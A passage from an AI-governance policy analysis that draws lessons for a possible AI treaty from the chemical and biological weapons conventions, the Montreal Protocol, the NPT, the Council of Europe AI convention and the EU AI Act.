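Since 2000, parties have had to refuse all trade in Schedule 2 chemicals with countries outside the treaty. They may sell Schedule 3 chemicals to an outsider only if its government certifies who will use them and for what peaceful purpose, and that nobody will pass them on. If the United States had stayed out, its chemical companies would have lost foreign customers and suppliers for Schedule 2 chemicals. The Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, also restricts trade with outsiders. An AI treaty could likewise restrict sales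 of advanced chips to outsiders, or their access to models.

The treaty does fairly well on equity. Parties fund the OPCW roughly in proportion to their UN dues, so rich countries contribute most. Each party has one vote in the annual conference, and the Executive Council divides its seats among regions while reserving some for countries with large chemical industries. A party attacked or threatened with chemical weapons can ask the others for protective equipment and antidotes, which gives countries with little or no chemical industry a reason to join besides trade. A promise of help after an AI-assisted cyberattack might appeal to similar countries.

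### Inspections that nobody requests

Routine inspections cover sites that governments have declared. Any party can also request a challenge inspection of any site on another party's territory, declared or not. That party's government may get only 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach its point of entry. It must let them in, but it can shield sensitive equipment and negotiate the boundary of the site for up to 24 hours. The Executive Council can stop a frivolous or abusive request, but only within 12 hours and with the votes of at least 31 of its 41 members.

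There is no public record of any party requesting a challenge inspection, though the Executive Council's agenda in July 2025 still included a report on readiness to conduct one (OPCW, 2025). A government that requests one may have to reveal how it got its information, and it will look foolish if the inspectors find nothing. The accused may also request an inspection in return. The OPCW's own staff cannot make the request instead. The Director-General reminded governments in the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025) that his staff cannot initiate an investigation when someone alleges the use of chemical weapons. Drafters of an AI treaty could reduce this problem by letting the inspectorate choose some undeclared sites itself, so that no government has to make an accusation.

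The convention forbids reservations to its articles, but the 1998 US implementing law lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. The law also bars inspectors from sending samples abroad for analysis, although the treaty gives them the right to use outside laboratories and requires at least two laboratories to test the samples. If every party passed a law like the American one, a government could refuse the inspection most likely to expose a violation. Under the Vienna Convention, national law is no excuse for breaking a treaty, but another government would have to invoke that rule.

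### Syria

Syria joined in 2013 under Western pressure over alleged gas attacks. Bashar al-Assad's government declared 26 sites and gave up the stocks it had declared, but kept others. UN and OPCW investigators later concluded that Syrian forces had used sarin and chlorine in attacks that killed or injured thousands, according to i24NEWS's *OPCW restores Syria's voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*. Chlorine is in none of the three schedules, presumably because industry uses so much of it. Using it as a weapon is still illegal, because the treaty defines chemical weapons by their purpose as well as their contents, but inspectors could not have detected the threat by monitoring a list of controlled chemicals.

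The other parties suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, eight years after it joined. The Associated Press's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026) noted that no member had received such a sanction before. The treaty allows the gravest cases to be referred to the UN Security Council, but Russia, Assad's ally, has a veto there. Losing a vote in The Hague can't have been much of a deterrent to a government that was already gassing its own citizens.

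The hidden weapons came to light only after rebels overthrew Assad in 2024. The new government opened undeclared sites to inspectors, and in May 2026 the OPCW announced that dozens of chemical bombs and rockets had been found. More than 100 sites beyond the original 26 may have played a part in the programme, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. Syria recovered its vote in July 2026. Its government has told the other parties that it lacks the money and expertise to clear up the remains alone (OPCW, 2026), so the treaty now gives practical help to a country it could not restrain. In November, Syria asked for a timetable for ending the special measures against it, according to Arab News' *Syria outlines efforts to tackle Assad chemical weapons legacy at OPCW meeting*.

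### The biological treaty, which has no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans biological weapons but has no inspection system. A party that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where a permanent member may veto the complaint. The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's original sponsors, but then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow admitted to the programme only in 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed.

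Negotiators later spent years on a plan to add inspections. The United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would endanger trade secrets and defence work without catching cheats. The argument had some force, because a chemical arsenal takes tonnes of material, while a biologist can grow a dangerous culture from a single vial, in equipment that a vaccine maker might also own. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* argues that the treaty already provides a legal basis for making companies screen orders for synthetic DNA, but predicts that governments will have difficulty agreeing on new obligations.

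Inspectors might not have stopped the Soviet programme, since Assad hid weapons from inspectors for a decade. But Biopreparat had tens of thousands of staff, and an operation that size is harder to hide when foreigners can ask to look around.

### Whether treaties work in general

Hoffman and colleagues studied a much wider range of agreements in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022). They collected 224 studies measuring the effects of treaties and statistically combined the results of the 82 better ones. According to the summary in *Ethical and Practical Considerations for an Agreement to Ensure Equitable Vaccine Access*, treaties often fell short of their aims, except in trade and finance. Enforcement mechanisms were the only feature under the drafters' control that seemed likely to improve treaties in other fields.

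This favours a treaty with penalties over another declaration, but it doesn't show that penalties cause success. Governments may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to keep, and those treaties would do better even if the penalties achieved nothing. Averages across such different fields are also hard to interpret. Researchers can measure whether a trade agreement increased trade, but an AI treaty would succeed mainly by preventing a disaster, which is harder to measure.

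"Enforcement" is also a broad term. *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, the plan for a review of this kind, counts "naming and shaming" as enforcement, along with fines and legal penalties. A drafter who knows that enforcement helps therefore still doesn't know whether to provide for fines or public criticism. Hoffman and colleagues also found that successful treaties work largely by changing what governments consider normal. That may be why the chemical treaty has kept 193 parties even though its punishments are so mild.

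### From chemical plants to AI developers

Most of the process for applying the Chemical Weapons Convention to private factories would work for AI. Inspectors could check a developer's records against the training runs it had declared, then write a confidential report limited to information relevant to compliance.

The OPCW spreads 241 inspections a year over thousands of plants, but there are so few frontier AI developers that an inspectorate of similar size could keep staff permanently at a dozen companies. The Schedule 1 rules are therefore a better precedent than those for ink factories. A country that makes nerve agents for research must normally do so at a single small facility, which is inspected regularly and monitored by instruments on the site. It must send the OPCW a detailed technical description at least 180 days before a new facility opens. Developers would resist giving the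 same notice before a training run, since Finke estimates that American models lead Chinese ones by little more than six months.

A more serious difficulty is that AI models can be copied, which makes them more like biological agents than chemicals. At the ink factory, inspectors can compare the thiodiglycol that came in with the amount that went into the ink, and so detect whether any has been diverted. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so a similar check would find nothing missing. Destruction is also harder to verify, because a developer that deletes a model in front of an inspector may have another copy elsewhere.

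An AI treaty would also need to revise its schedules faster. The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention first added chemicals to Schedule 1 in 2020, two years after an attack in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok nerve agent, a type the schedule did not yet cover. That delay was tolerable for chemicals, but several generations of AI models would appear in two years.

The industry's cooperation will be the hardest part to reproduce. The ink factory loses no business by not making mustard gas, and an inspection takes a few days of staff time. An AI treaty, however, would restrict a frontier developer's main product, and the developer stays in business by training increasingly capable models. The chemical treaty can also leave peaceful work alone, because it bans weapons but permits the same chemical in ink. An AI developer with peaceful intentions may still release a model that helps a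 novice make a virus, so inspectors would have to judge the product as well as its purpose, and sometimes tell an honest company to stop.

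## The Montreal Protocol and the nuclear treaty: benefits in exchange for restraint

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 made companies stop selling a legitimate product. It phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Developing countries had done little of the damage, and they got the time and money they wanted to give up CFCs.

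The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, made a comparable offer to countries without nuclear weapons. It promised them peaceful nuclear technology and disarmament talks among the countries that had nuclear weapons. Many of the non-nuclear countries complain that they are still waiting for disarmament.

### How the ozone treaty works

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* limits each country's consumption of these substances, defined as production plus imports minus exports. Industrialised countries first had to freeze their CFC consumption at the 1986 level, then cut it to 80% of that level from July 1993 and to 50% from July 1998. A producing country could exceed the 1993 production limit by up to 10% of its 1986 output, partly to supply developing countries.

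These targets soon looked too weak. In 1990 the parties agreed to end CFC consumption by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for industrialised countries forward to 1996. They could move quickly because a two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on any chemical the treaty already covers, and the new limits bind every party without further ratification. That majority must include most of the developing countries that vote and most of the other countries that vote. An AI treaty could use the same rule to lower a cap on training runs as algorithms improve. Adding a new chemical takes longer, because countries have to ratify an amendment. The latest amendment, agreed in Kigali in 2016, covers HFCs, and its limits began in 2019, according to the text published by the Government of Canada.

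Apart from small exceptions, such as servicing old equipment, the main deadlines are now:

| Chemicals | Industrialised countries | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| CFCs | End by 1996 | End by 2010 |
| HCFCs (substitutes that do less damage to ozone) | End by 2020 | End by 2030 |
| HFCs (substitutes that spare ozone but warm the climate) | Cut 85% by 2036 | Cut 80% by 2045 or 85% by 2047 |

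The later dates for developing countries go back to Article 5 of the original treaty, which East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1989), reprinted in English. A developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year could delay each limit by ten years, provided it stayed below that figure. A country of 50 million people could therefore use up to 15,000 tonnes a year during the delay. Its later limits would start from 0.3 kilograms per person or from its average consumption in 1995–1997, whichever was lower. Basing limits on future consumption rewards a country for using more until then, but the cap per person reduced that incentive. If an AI treaty exempted latecomers for ten years, it would need a similar cap, or the exemption would favour whoever built the most data centres before it ended.

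China and India did not join the Montreal Protocol until 1991 and 1992, after the parties had agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra cost of complying. For example, the Fund can pay for the equipment a refrigerator factory needs to switch to a new coolant. By June 2026 it had allocated $4.5 billion to developing countries, according to its *Pioneering environmental change*. In 2025 it approved $138 million for 286 projects, an average of less than $500,000 each, according to its review of that year.

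Governments refill the Multilateral Fund every three years. The budget for 2024–2026 is $965 million, the largest on the Fund's list, but only $525.6 million of it is new contributions. About $429 million comes from contributions due in the previous period and other sources, according to the UN Environment Programme's *Decision XXXV/1*. Delegates spent most of their first day in Bangkok on the next budget, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 13 July 2026*. The final negotiation was due in November, according to the Canadian research institute IISD (2026).

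Seven developing and seven industrialised countries sit on the committee that approves the projects, so the donors cannot decide alone. A developing country that cannot comply because the promised help has not arrived may notify the other parties. Nobody may then start non-compliance proceedings against it until the parties have met to decide what to do. These rules give recipients some leverage that they would lack if the money were a gift.

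The treaty also gave countries an economic reason to join. Under UNEP's *Article 4*, parties have had to ban CFC imports from non-members since January 1990. From 1993, according to the Gesetzblatt der DDR, a party could no longer subtract exports to non-members when calculating its consumption. A party that made 100 tonnes and sold 20 of them to a non-member would count as having used all 100, so it would have to cut its own use to make the sale. Each country that joined shrank the market left to non-members. Today 197 states and the European Union have ratified the treaty.

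Under the Montreal Protocol, countries report their own figures and no permanent inspectors check them, but scientists can measure CFCs in the air. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions fell again. An AI treaty couldn't be checked this way, because a training run leaves nothing in the air for foreign scientists to measure.

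When Russia announced it would miss the 1996 deadline, the other parties restricted its CFC exports and donors paid to close its factories. Production ended in 2000. Few treaties have dealt with a large country's breach so well. It helped that Russia was short of money and had no strategic reason to want CFCs.

### Why DuPont changed sides

The American company DuPont was the world's largest producer of CFCs. After two chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy ozone, DuPont disputed the evidence and lobbied against limits, though it promised to stop production if credible science showed a threat to health. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. DuPont looked for substitutes but largely gave up around 1980, because they would cost several times as much as CFCs and nobody had to buy them.

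In September 1986 an American industry group that included DuPont backed an international limit on growth in CFC production, a much weaker measure than the 50% cut agreed in the treaty a year later. In early March 1988 DuPont was still telling three US senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Later that month, after a panel led by NASA reported ozone losses over populated parts of the northern hemisphere, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. By the early 1990s DuPont and its British rival ICI were racing to open plants for HFC-134a, a new coolant for refrigerators and car air conditioning.

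Regulation probably explains most of this. A lawsuit had forced the US government to decide by 1987 whether to restrict CFCs further. American producers feared a national rule that would not bind their European competitors, so they preferred an international one. Limits also solved the problem that had stopped the research in 1980, because customers who couldn't get enough CFCs would pay more for substitutes. DuPont could afford the change because CFCs made up only about 2% of its sales.

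The hope of patents may explain why DuPont invested so quickly once the limits were certain. It is also a popular explanation for the company's change of sides, but it fits that less well. The patents on the main CFCs had expired long before, and many companies made the chemicals, so profits were modest. The substitutes required new manufacturing processes that a company could patent. In 1986, however, no producer had a replacement for the main uses ready to sell, and DuPont could not be sure of winning the new market. It did lose part of the old market, as some electronics makers switched to cleaning circuit boards with water or a solvent made from orange peel.

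The treaty therefore left the companies competing as hard as before, but over a safer product. An AI treaty might do something similar by setting a standard that takes skill to meet. Fable 5, one of the models that Washington restricted in June 2026, had stronger safeguards than any model before it, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and many users complained that they blocked too much. Safeguards like these can drive customers away. If a treaty required every developer to match them, a developer that already had them would gain an advantage and a reason to support the rule. Its competitors would suspect, perhaps correctly, that it had helped write the rule for its own benefit.

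The ozone problem was easier partly because refrigerator buyers didn't care which gas kept their food cold, whereas buyers of frontier AI want the same capability that creates much of the danger. Companies also improve only what the rules measure. The HFCs that replaced CFCs spared the ozone layer but turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments took almost thirty years to agree to limit them. Developers racing to pass a test of whether their models help people make biological weapons might likewise neglect risks the test left out.

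### The nuclear bargain

Under the NPT, only states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 count as nuclear-weapon states: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Article I forbids these states to give nuclear weapons to anyone or to help other states make them. Article II forbids the other parties to acquire nuclear weapons. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft AI treaty, cites Article I as the precedent for its opening pledge.

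In return, Article IV recognises every party's right to peaceful nuclear energy and requires parties that can help others develop it to do so. Article VI requires all parties to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a division of labour in which the NPT sets out the commitments and the IAEA checks them. Each non-nuclear party declares its nuclear material under Article III. Inspectors compare these declarations with what they can measure, and use seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits. They know roughly what to look for, because a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium. The five nuclear-weapon states do not have to accept these inspections, though each has volunteered some civilian sites.

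Sharing peaceful technology has sometimes helped a country build a bomb. In 1974 India, which had not joined the NPT, exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Iraq, which had joined, ran a secret weapons programme alongside the sites that inspectors were visiting, and the programme came to light only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA then wrote an additional agreement that lets inspectors visit more places, including undeclared ones, but a country can decline to sign it. North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. A country can leave the treaty on only three months' notice, and it keeps its scientists' expertise.

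The main complaint about the NPT is that the nuclear-weapon states have not kept their side of it. Nine countries still hold about 12,000 warheads, most of them American or Russian, and they are modernising their arsenals. New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest arsenals, expired in February 2026. In 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

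The nuclear-weapon states reply that they have cut their arsenals since the mid-1980s, when the world had about 70,000 warheads, and that Article VI sets no deadline. They have made those cuts, but more because the Cold War ended than because countries without the bomb pressed for them. The legal argument is weaker, because the International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that states must conclude disarmament talks as well as hold them. A better defence is that non-nuclear states benefit from each other's restraint, as Argentina is safer if Brazil has no bomb, regardless of what the United States does with its own weapons.

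The same resentment could arise over AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) notes that plans relying on a club of advanced states risk dividing the world into ranks, a criticism the nuclear regime has also faced. It also discusses Boudreaux and colleagues, who argue that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop others getting the bomb. They doubt there will be a similar agreement on AI until the major powers see the benefits of mutual restraint.

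An AI treaty could avoid the worst of the complaint by setting dates and amounts, as the ozone treaty did. Anyone could check in 1996 whether a rich country had stopped using CFCs, but Article VI of the nuclear treaty sets no deadline, so nobody can name the day on which a nuclear-weapon state broke it. If the United States and China kept training frontier models while other countries abstained "for the time being", those countries would be wise to ask for a fixed end date.

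### What an AI treaty could share

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology. They compare the Chamberlens, a family of London surgeons who kept the obstetric forceps secret for over three generations, with Volvo, which let other carmakers use its three-point seat belt without paying royalties. If they are right, a treaty that offers AI only in exchange for restraint has a moral problem, because people whose government refuses to join have the same claim as everyone else, and most of them had no say in the refusal.

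A partial solution is to share safety tools and basic services with everyone and attach conditions only to the most capable AI. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's argument that human rights give people a claim to technology supports roughly this division, because they concede that the claim weakens once people's basic needs are met. A health service that helps a nurse recognise sepsis would be shared without conditions, while access to the newest frontier model would usually come with them.

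Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, discuss what states or companies could share: the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, or money. They also suggest sharing decisions. The options differ in how much danger they spread and in how easily the supplier can take them back:

| What is shared | Main attraction for the recipient | Main danger | Can the supplier take it back? |
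|---|---|---|---|
| Access to models over the internet | Useful immediately | Dependence on the supplier | Yes, within hours |
| Cloud computing | Can build and run its own systems | Training a dangerous model | Yes, within hours |
| Chips | Control over its own computing | Training a dangerous model unseen | Not without special hardware |
| Model weights | Private, independent use | Theft, and removal of safeguards | No |
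| Expertise | Can adapt and test AI for local needs | Spread of training methods | No |
| Money | Can buy whatever it needs most | Waste or diversion | Only future payments |
| A vote | Influence over the rules | Slow decisions | Only by changing the rules |

Internet access is cheap to supply but may not be cheap to use. In early 2025, moderate use of a leading Anthropic model cost about $18 a month, which Dennis and colleagues put at 9% of monthly economic output per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. Prices for a given level of ability have been falling quickly, so the lack of internet connections may be a longer-lasting obstacle than price. About a third of the world's people have no reliable internet access, so free access to a model doesn't help them.

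Money is the most flexible option and spreads the least capability, but it is hard to get anyone to pay. In 2023 only five of 31 rich countries exceeded the UN target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid. The ozone treaty shows that a well-designed fund can be fairly small. Its three-year budget is $965 million, a thousandth of the $965 billion at which investors valued Anthropic in May 2026 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). But that fund only has to cover the cost of switching to another chemical. Countries that gave up building frontier AI might want compensation for the industry they could have had, and nobody knows how to calculate that.

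Voting rights would cost almost nothing to grant, and they are scarce in international AI governance. According to a UN count cited by Dennis and colleagues, 118 countries had joined none of seven major international AI initiatives outside the UN, while every G7 member had joined all of them. The ozone treaty's double majority would suit an AI treaty well, because neither countries with frontier developers nor those without them could change the rules alone.

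Sharing chips or training methods carries the greatest risk. A country with more chips can train models that outsiders have not tested, and it may also get close enough to the leader to think a race is worth entering. Sharing money and finished services seems better because it lowers enmity, in the race model's sense, without doing much to help the country catch up.

### Access with conditions

Dennis and colleagues suggest keeping shared models behind an interface that limits what users can change, and having cloud companies check that nobody uses shared computing power to train a high-risk model. These measures would make some sharing compatible with security, but they would also let a foreign company see, at least in outline, what a country is doing with its AI.

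Other proposals use access as a reason to join. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests a Secure Chips Agreement that would cut off countries that don't join from the most advanced chips. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a plan in which states would earn a safety certificate partly by restricting trade in AI products with states that lack one. Like the ozone treaty's trade ban, this restriction should get stronger as more countries join. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, a newsletter article by wrtaigovernance, focuses on rewards, arguing that the United States could share money or monitored access to private frontier models to secure agreements that help all sides.

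Conditions like these can turn into coercion. Dennis and colleagues warn that a frontier state could introduce new export controls on technology that the market would have spread anyway, then present their removal as a benefit. A country that had been buying chips freely would have to make concessions to regain that access. The CFC trade ban was less open to this abuse because it applied to all outsiders, took effect on dates fixed in advance, and came with money from the Fund.

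Special hardware might offer recipients better protection. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes chips that could run a shared model privately in another country without letting anyone extract its weights or remove its safeguards. The supplier could not withdraw the model afterwards. This would solve much of the problem if the chips worked as intended, but it would also remove a safety measure. If testers later found that the model could help a novice make a virus, only the recipient could switch off its copy, so the treaty would need a procedure for asking it to do so.

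### What governments have offered so far

The AI Impact Summit in February 2026 produced a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, a voluntary framework for widening affordable access to basic AI resources, according to The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The summit also announced two collections, one of successful AI projects for other countries to copy and one of safety tools and benchmarks. The number of countries and organisations endorsing the summit's declaration later rose to 91, according to Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

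The United States signed this statement after refusing to sign the Paris summit's a year earlier. The head of its delegation, Michael Kratsios, had just told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI," as Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026) reported. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, took the American signature as evidence that the text suited AI companies. But Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns for AI safety, thought it important that there were any commitments at all and wanted governments to build binding ones on them. That could happen, since the Montreal Protocol grew out of a vague 1985 convention. For now, the commitments are not binding, so a country that never receives the promised access cannot claim a breach.

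The UN has done little more than encourage such help. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution, proposed by China, that calls for international cooperation on AI capacity in developing countries. The same year, the UN's AI advisory body recommended a global fund for AI. Frontier states have also made offers. In 2024 an American partnership pledged $100 million for AI access and training in developing countries, and a Chinese initiative of 2023 lists shared benefits among its principles, according to Dennis and colleagues. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) argue in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* that rivalry between the two countries strongly influences how AI's benefits spread. A developing country may benefit from the two competing for its support, but it is less likely to get help that requires them to agree.

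On 12 June 2026, three days after releasing Fable 5, Anthropic received a US government order that led it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners both inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. It was the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds, according to the National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

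The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood it to be about a way of getting Fable to find software flaws, and argued that other public models could find the same flaws without any trick. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, and foreign governments could not judge whether it was right because the United States had not published its evidence. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the release, but British customers lost the model along with everyone else.

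The American government relaxed the order in stages. It first let Anthropic restore Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Fable returned worldwide about a week later. According to Bove, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests. Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test future models before release. It also proposed a common scale for rating the severity of methods for bypassing a model's safeguards, which other governments could at least use to assess a future suspension.

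The practical damage was probably small, because few people can have come to depend on Fable in three days and Anthropic's older models stayed available. A cutoff would do much more harm to a country that had run its tax office or hospitals on one model for several years. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's minister for AI, responded by raising the question of technological sovereignty and pointing to a £1.1 billion government investment in AI chips, according to AM.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026). That reaction is natural, since countries that cannot rely on someone else's AI have a good reason to build their own, but it is a problem for anyone who hopes to trade access for restraint.

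The Multilateral Fund avoids this difficulty because a factory keeps its new equipment even if the donors later change their minds. Access to models over the internet can be suspended, so a treaty could require written reasons for a suspension, a substitute model in the meantime, and a quick review by a body on which recipients have votes. It could also require any suspension on safety grounds to apply to the supplier's own citizens. A government would be slower to cut off access as a bargaining tactic if it had to cut off its own companies too.

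## The Council of Europe convention and the EU AI Act: binding rules already adopted

Governments have also adopted binding rules for AI itself. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the European Union, opened the first AI treaty for signature in September 2024. The EU's AI Act, also from 2024, is a law rather than a treaty. It applies in 27 countries and gives a single authority, the European Commission, power over any frontier developer that sells there.

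The Council of Europe convention is not in force, and it would barely affect frontier developers if it were. The EU AI Act already affects them, though so far mostly by requiring them to answer questions.

### What the convention requires

The Council of Europe convention requires parties to ensure that AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2024). Its seven principles are human dignity and autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability, and safe innovation. Parties must also assess the risks of AI systems and give people a way to complain.

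Suppose a housing office uses an AI system to decide who gets help with rent, and the system rejects a woman's application. The government must have documented how the system works, and it must give her enough information to contest the decision and an authority to complain to. Where appropriate, the government should also have required tests before the office used the system. These rules help protect her if the housing office is careless.

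These rules do much less about a developer whose unreleased model helps a novice make a virus. Parties must apply the convention to public bodies and to companies working for them. For other companies, a party must "address" the risks, either by applying the convention's principles to them directly or by taking "other appropriate measures". According to Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the Dutch government's record of the treaty, Norway chose the first option and Ukraine the second, while the EU will apply the principles through the AI Act.

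The convention also excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with people's rights. It does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still respect international law. A company could therefore train a dangerous model, test it and give it to an army, and the convention would cover little of this. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that eight jurisdictions in its sample had negotiated or signed the convention, and that doing so gave them no duty aimed at general-purpose AI models.

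Article 16 is the closest the convention comes to giving safety priority. It requires each party to assess whether it needs a moratorium or ban on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government could probably comply by making a brief assessment and deciding against a ban.

Monitoring is also light. Within two years of joining, and periodically after that, each party reports on what it has done. A Conference of the Parties, a meeting of all member governments, decides on the format of the reports, discusses problems and makes recommendations. Each party must also have an independent domestic body that oversees compliance. The convention has no international inspectors, and governments settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. An amendment takes effect only if every party accepts it, whereas the ozone treaty allows limits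 to be tightened by a two-thirds vote.

### Twenty-one signatures and one ratification

Albania became the 21st signatory to the Council of Europe convention in June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). The others include the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan, Israel and the EU. On 23 October, Overheid.nl listed only one ratification, which the EU had deposited on 15 May.

The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so at least three of the remaining four ratifications must come from member states. The convention enters into force between three and four months after the fifth ratification. Even if four more governments had ratified on 24 October, it could not have come into force before 1 February 2027.

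The EU could ratify early because the AI Act already did most of what the convention asks. Other governments found signing more attractive than ratifying. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) describes the work of Mujib Jimoh, an international lawyer who calls the convention "expressive hard law" because it is a binding treaty in form but for now works mainly as a signal. A government that signs can say that it supports human rights in AI. Ratifying may require a vote in parliament and new laws, and it would start a conference that could gradually turn broad principles into specific expectations. Governments may also hesitate to ratify while their competitors are not taking on similar duties. If that fear holds them back from such a mild treaty, the prospects for a stricter one are not encouraging.

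### The case for a flexible treaty

Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, a report for the Global Public Policy Institute, explains how the convention became so mild. The European Commission and the United States dominated the talks. The Commission wanted the treaty to cover private companies unless a party opted out. The Biden administration would accept binding rules only for AI in the public sector, partly because Congress had not given it the power to regulate companies more widely. Canada, Japan and Britain backed the American position, which largely prevailed.

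The two sides' roles were reversed on national security. American officials wanted the treaty to cover it, so that a state such as China could not join without accepting limits on its security services. EU governments wanted to keep their control over security and insisted on leaving it out.

Company representatives realised early that the treaty would create no new direct duties for them, and far fewer attended the negotiations after the draft of July 2023. The chemical industry, by contrast, had helped to design the inspections of its own factories. Continued participation by a trade association may be a sign that the rules will matter.

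Hoxtell concludes that the exemptions will probably limit the treaty's effectiveness and that the United States is highly unlikely to ratify it under Trump. But he also sees benefits in the treaty's flexibility, because a treaty of broad principles can attract more countries and does not go out of date when the technology changes. The Council of Europe's 2001 cybercrime convention is still in use for much the same reason. EU countries gave up little by accepting a weak text, since the AI Act would bind them anyway. Countries with no AI law get an easy starting point and practical help, such as the Council of Europe's June 2025 training for people from 30 countries in a voluntary method for assessing the effects of AI on human rights.

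The argument about attracting more countries looks weaker than it did in 2024. Negotiators gave up automatic coverage of companies largely to get the American signature, which means little without ratification. A better argument is that a vague treaty can lead to a strict one, as it did for ozone, and according to the preamble, further agreements on specific issues are expected. Slow ratification need not prevent a stronger agreement, since governments signed the Montreal Protocol before the 1985 ozone convention came into force in 1988.

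The ozone negotiators, however, could talk to all the important producers, whereas China, India and Russia took no part in negotiating the AI convention. Hoxtell describes the convention as open to any state, but under Article 31 a country that did not help negotiate it needs an invitation and the consent of every existing party, so any one party could keep China out.

The convention also does little for equity between states. Each party has an equal say in the conference, which is more than most AI initiatives offer, but no party has to share models, computing power or money.

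### What the AI Act asks of frontier developers

The AI Act binds companies directly, without each government having to pass its own statute. It covers American and Chinese developers when they put models on the European market. Like the convention, it exempts military and national security uses.

All providers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, must keep technical documentation, tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained using more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. A data centre with 25,000 modern AI chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would reach that total in under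 twelve days.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is not dangerous despite its size. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as dangerous, for example after a warning from its scientific panel of 60 experts. This partly solves the problem that compute is only a rough guide to danger, because developers must report models above the threshold, but the Commission can consider other evidence when classifying them.

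Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) sets out the extra duties. The developer must evaluate its model, including by organised attempts to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risks it finds. It must record serious incidents, report them to the authorities, and protect the model and the buildings and machines that house it against cyberattack. The developer still has these duties if it releases the weights openly.

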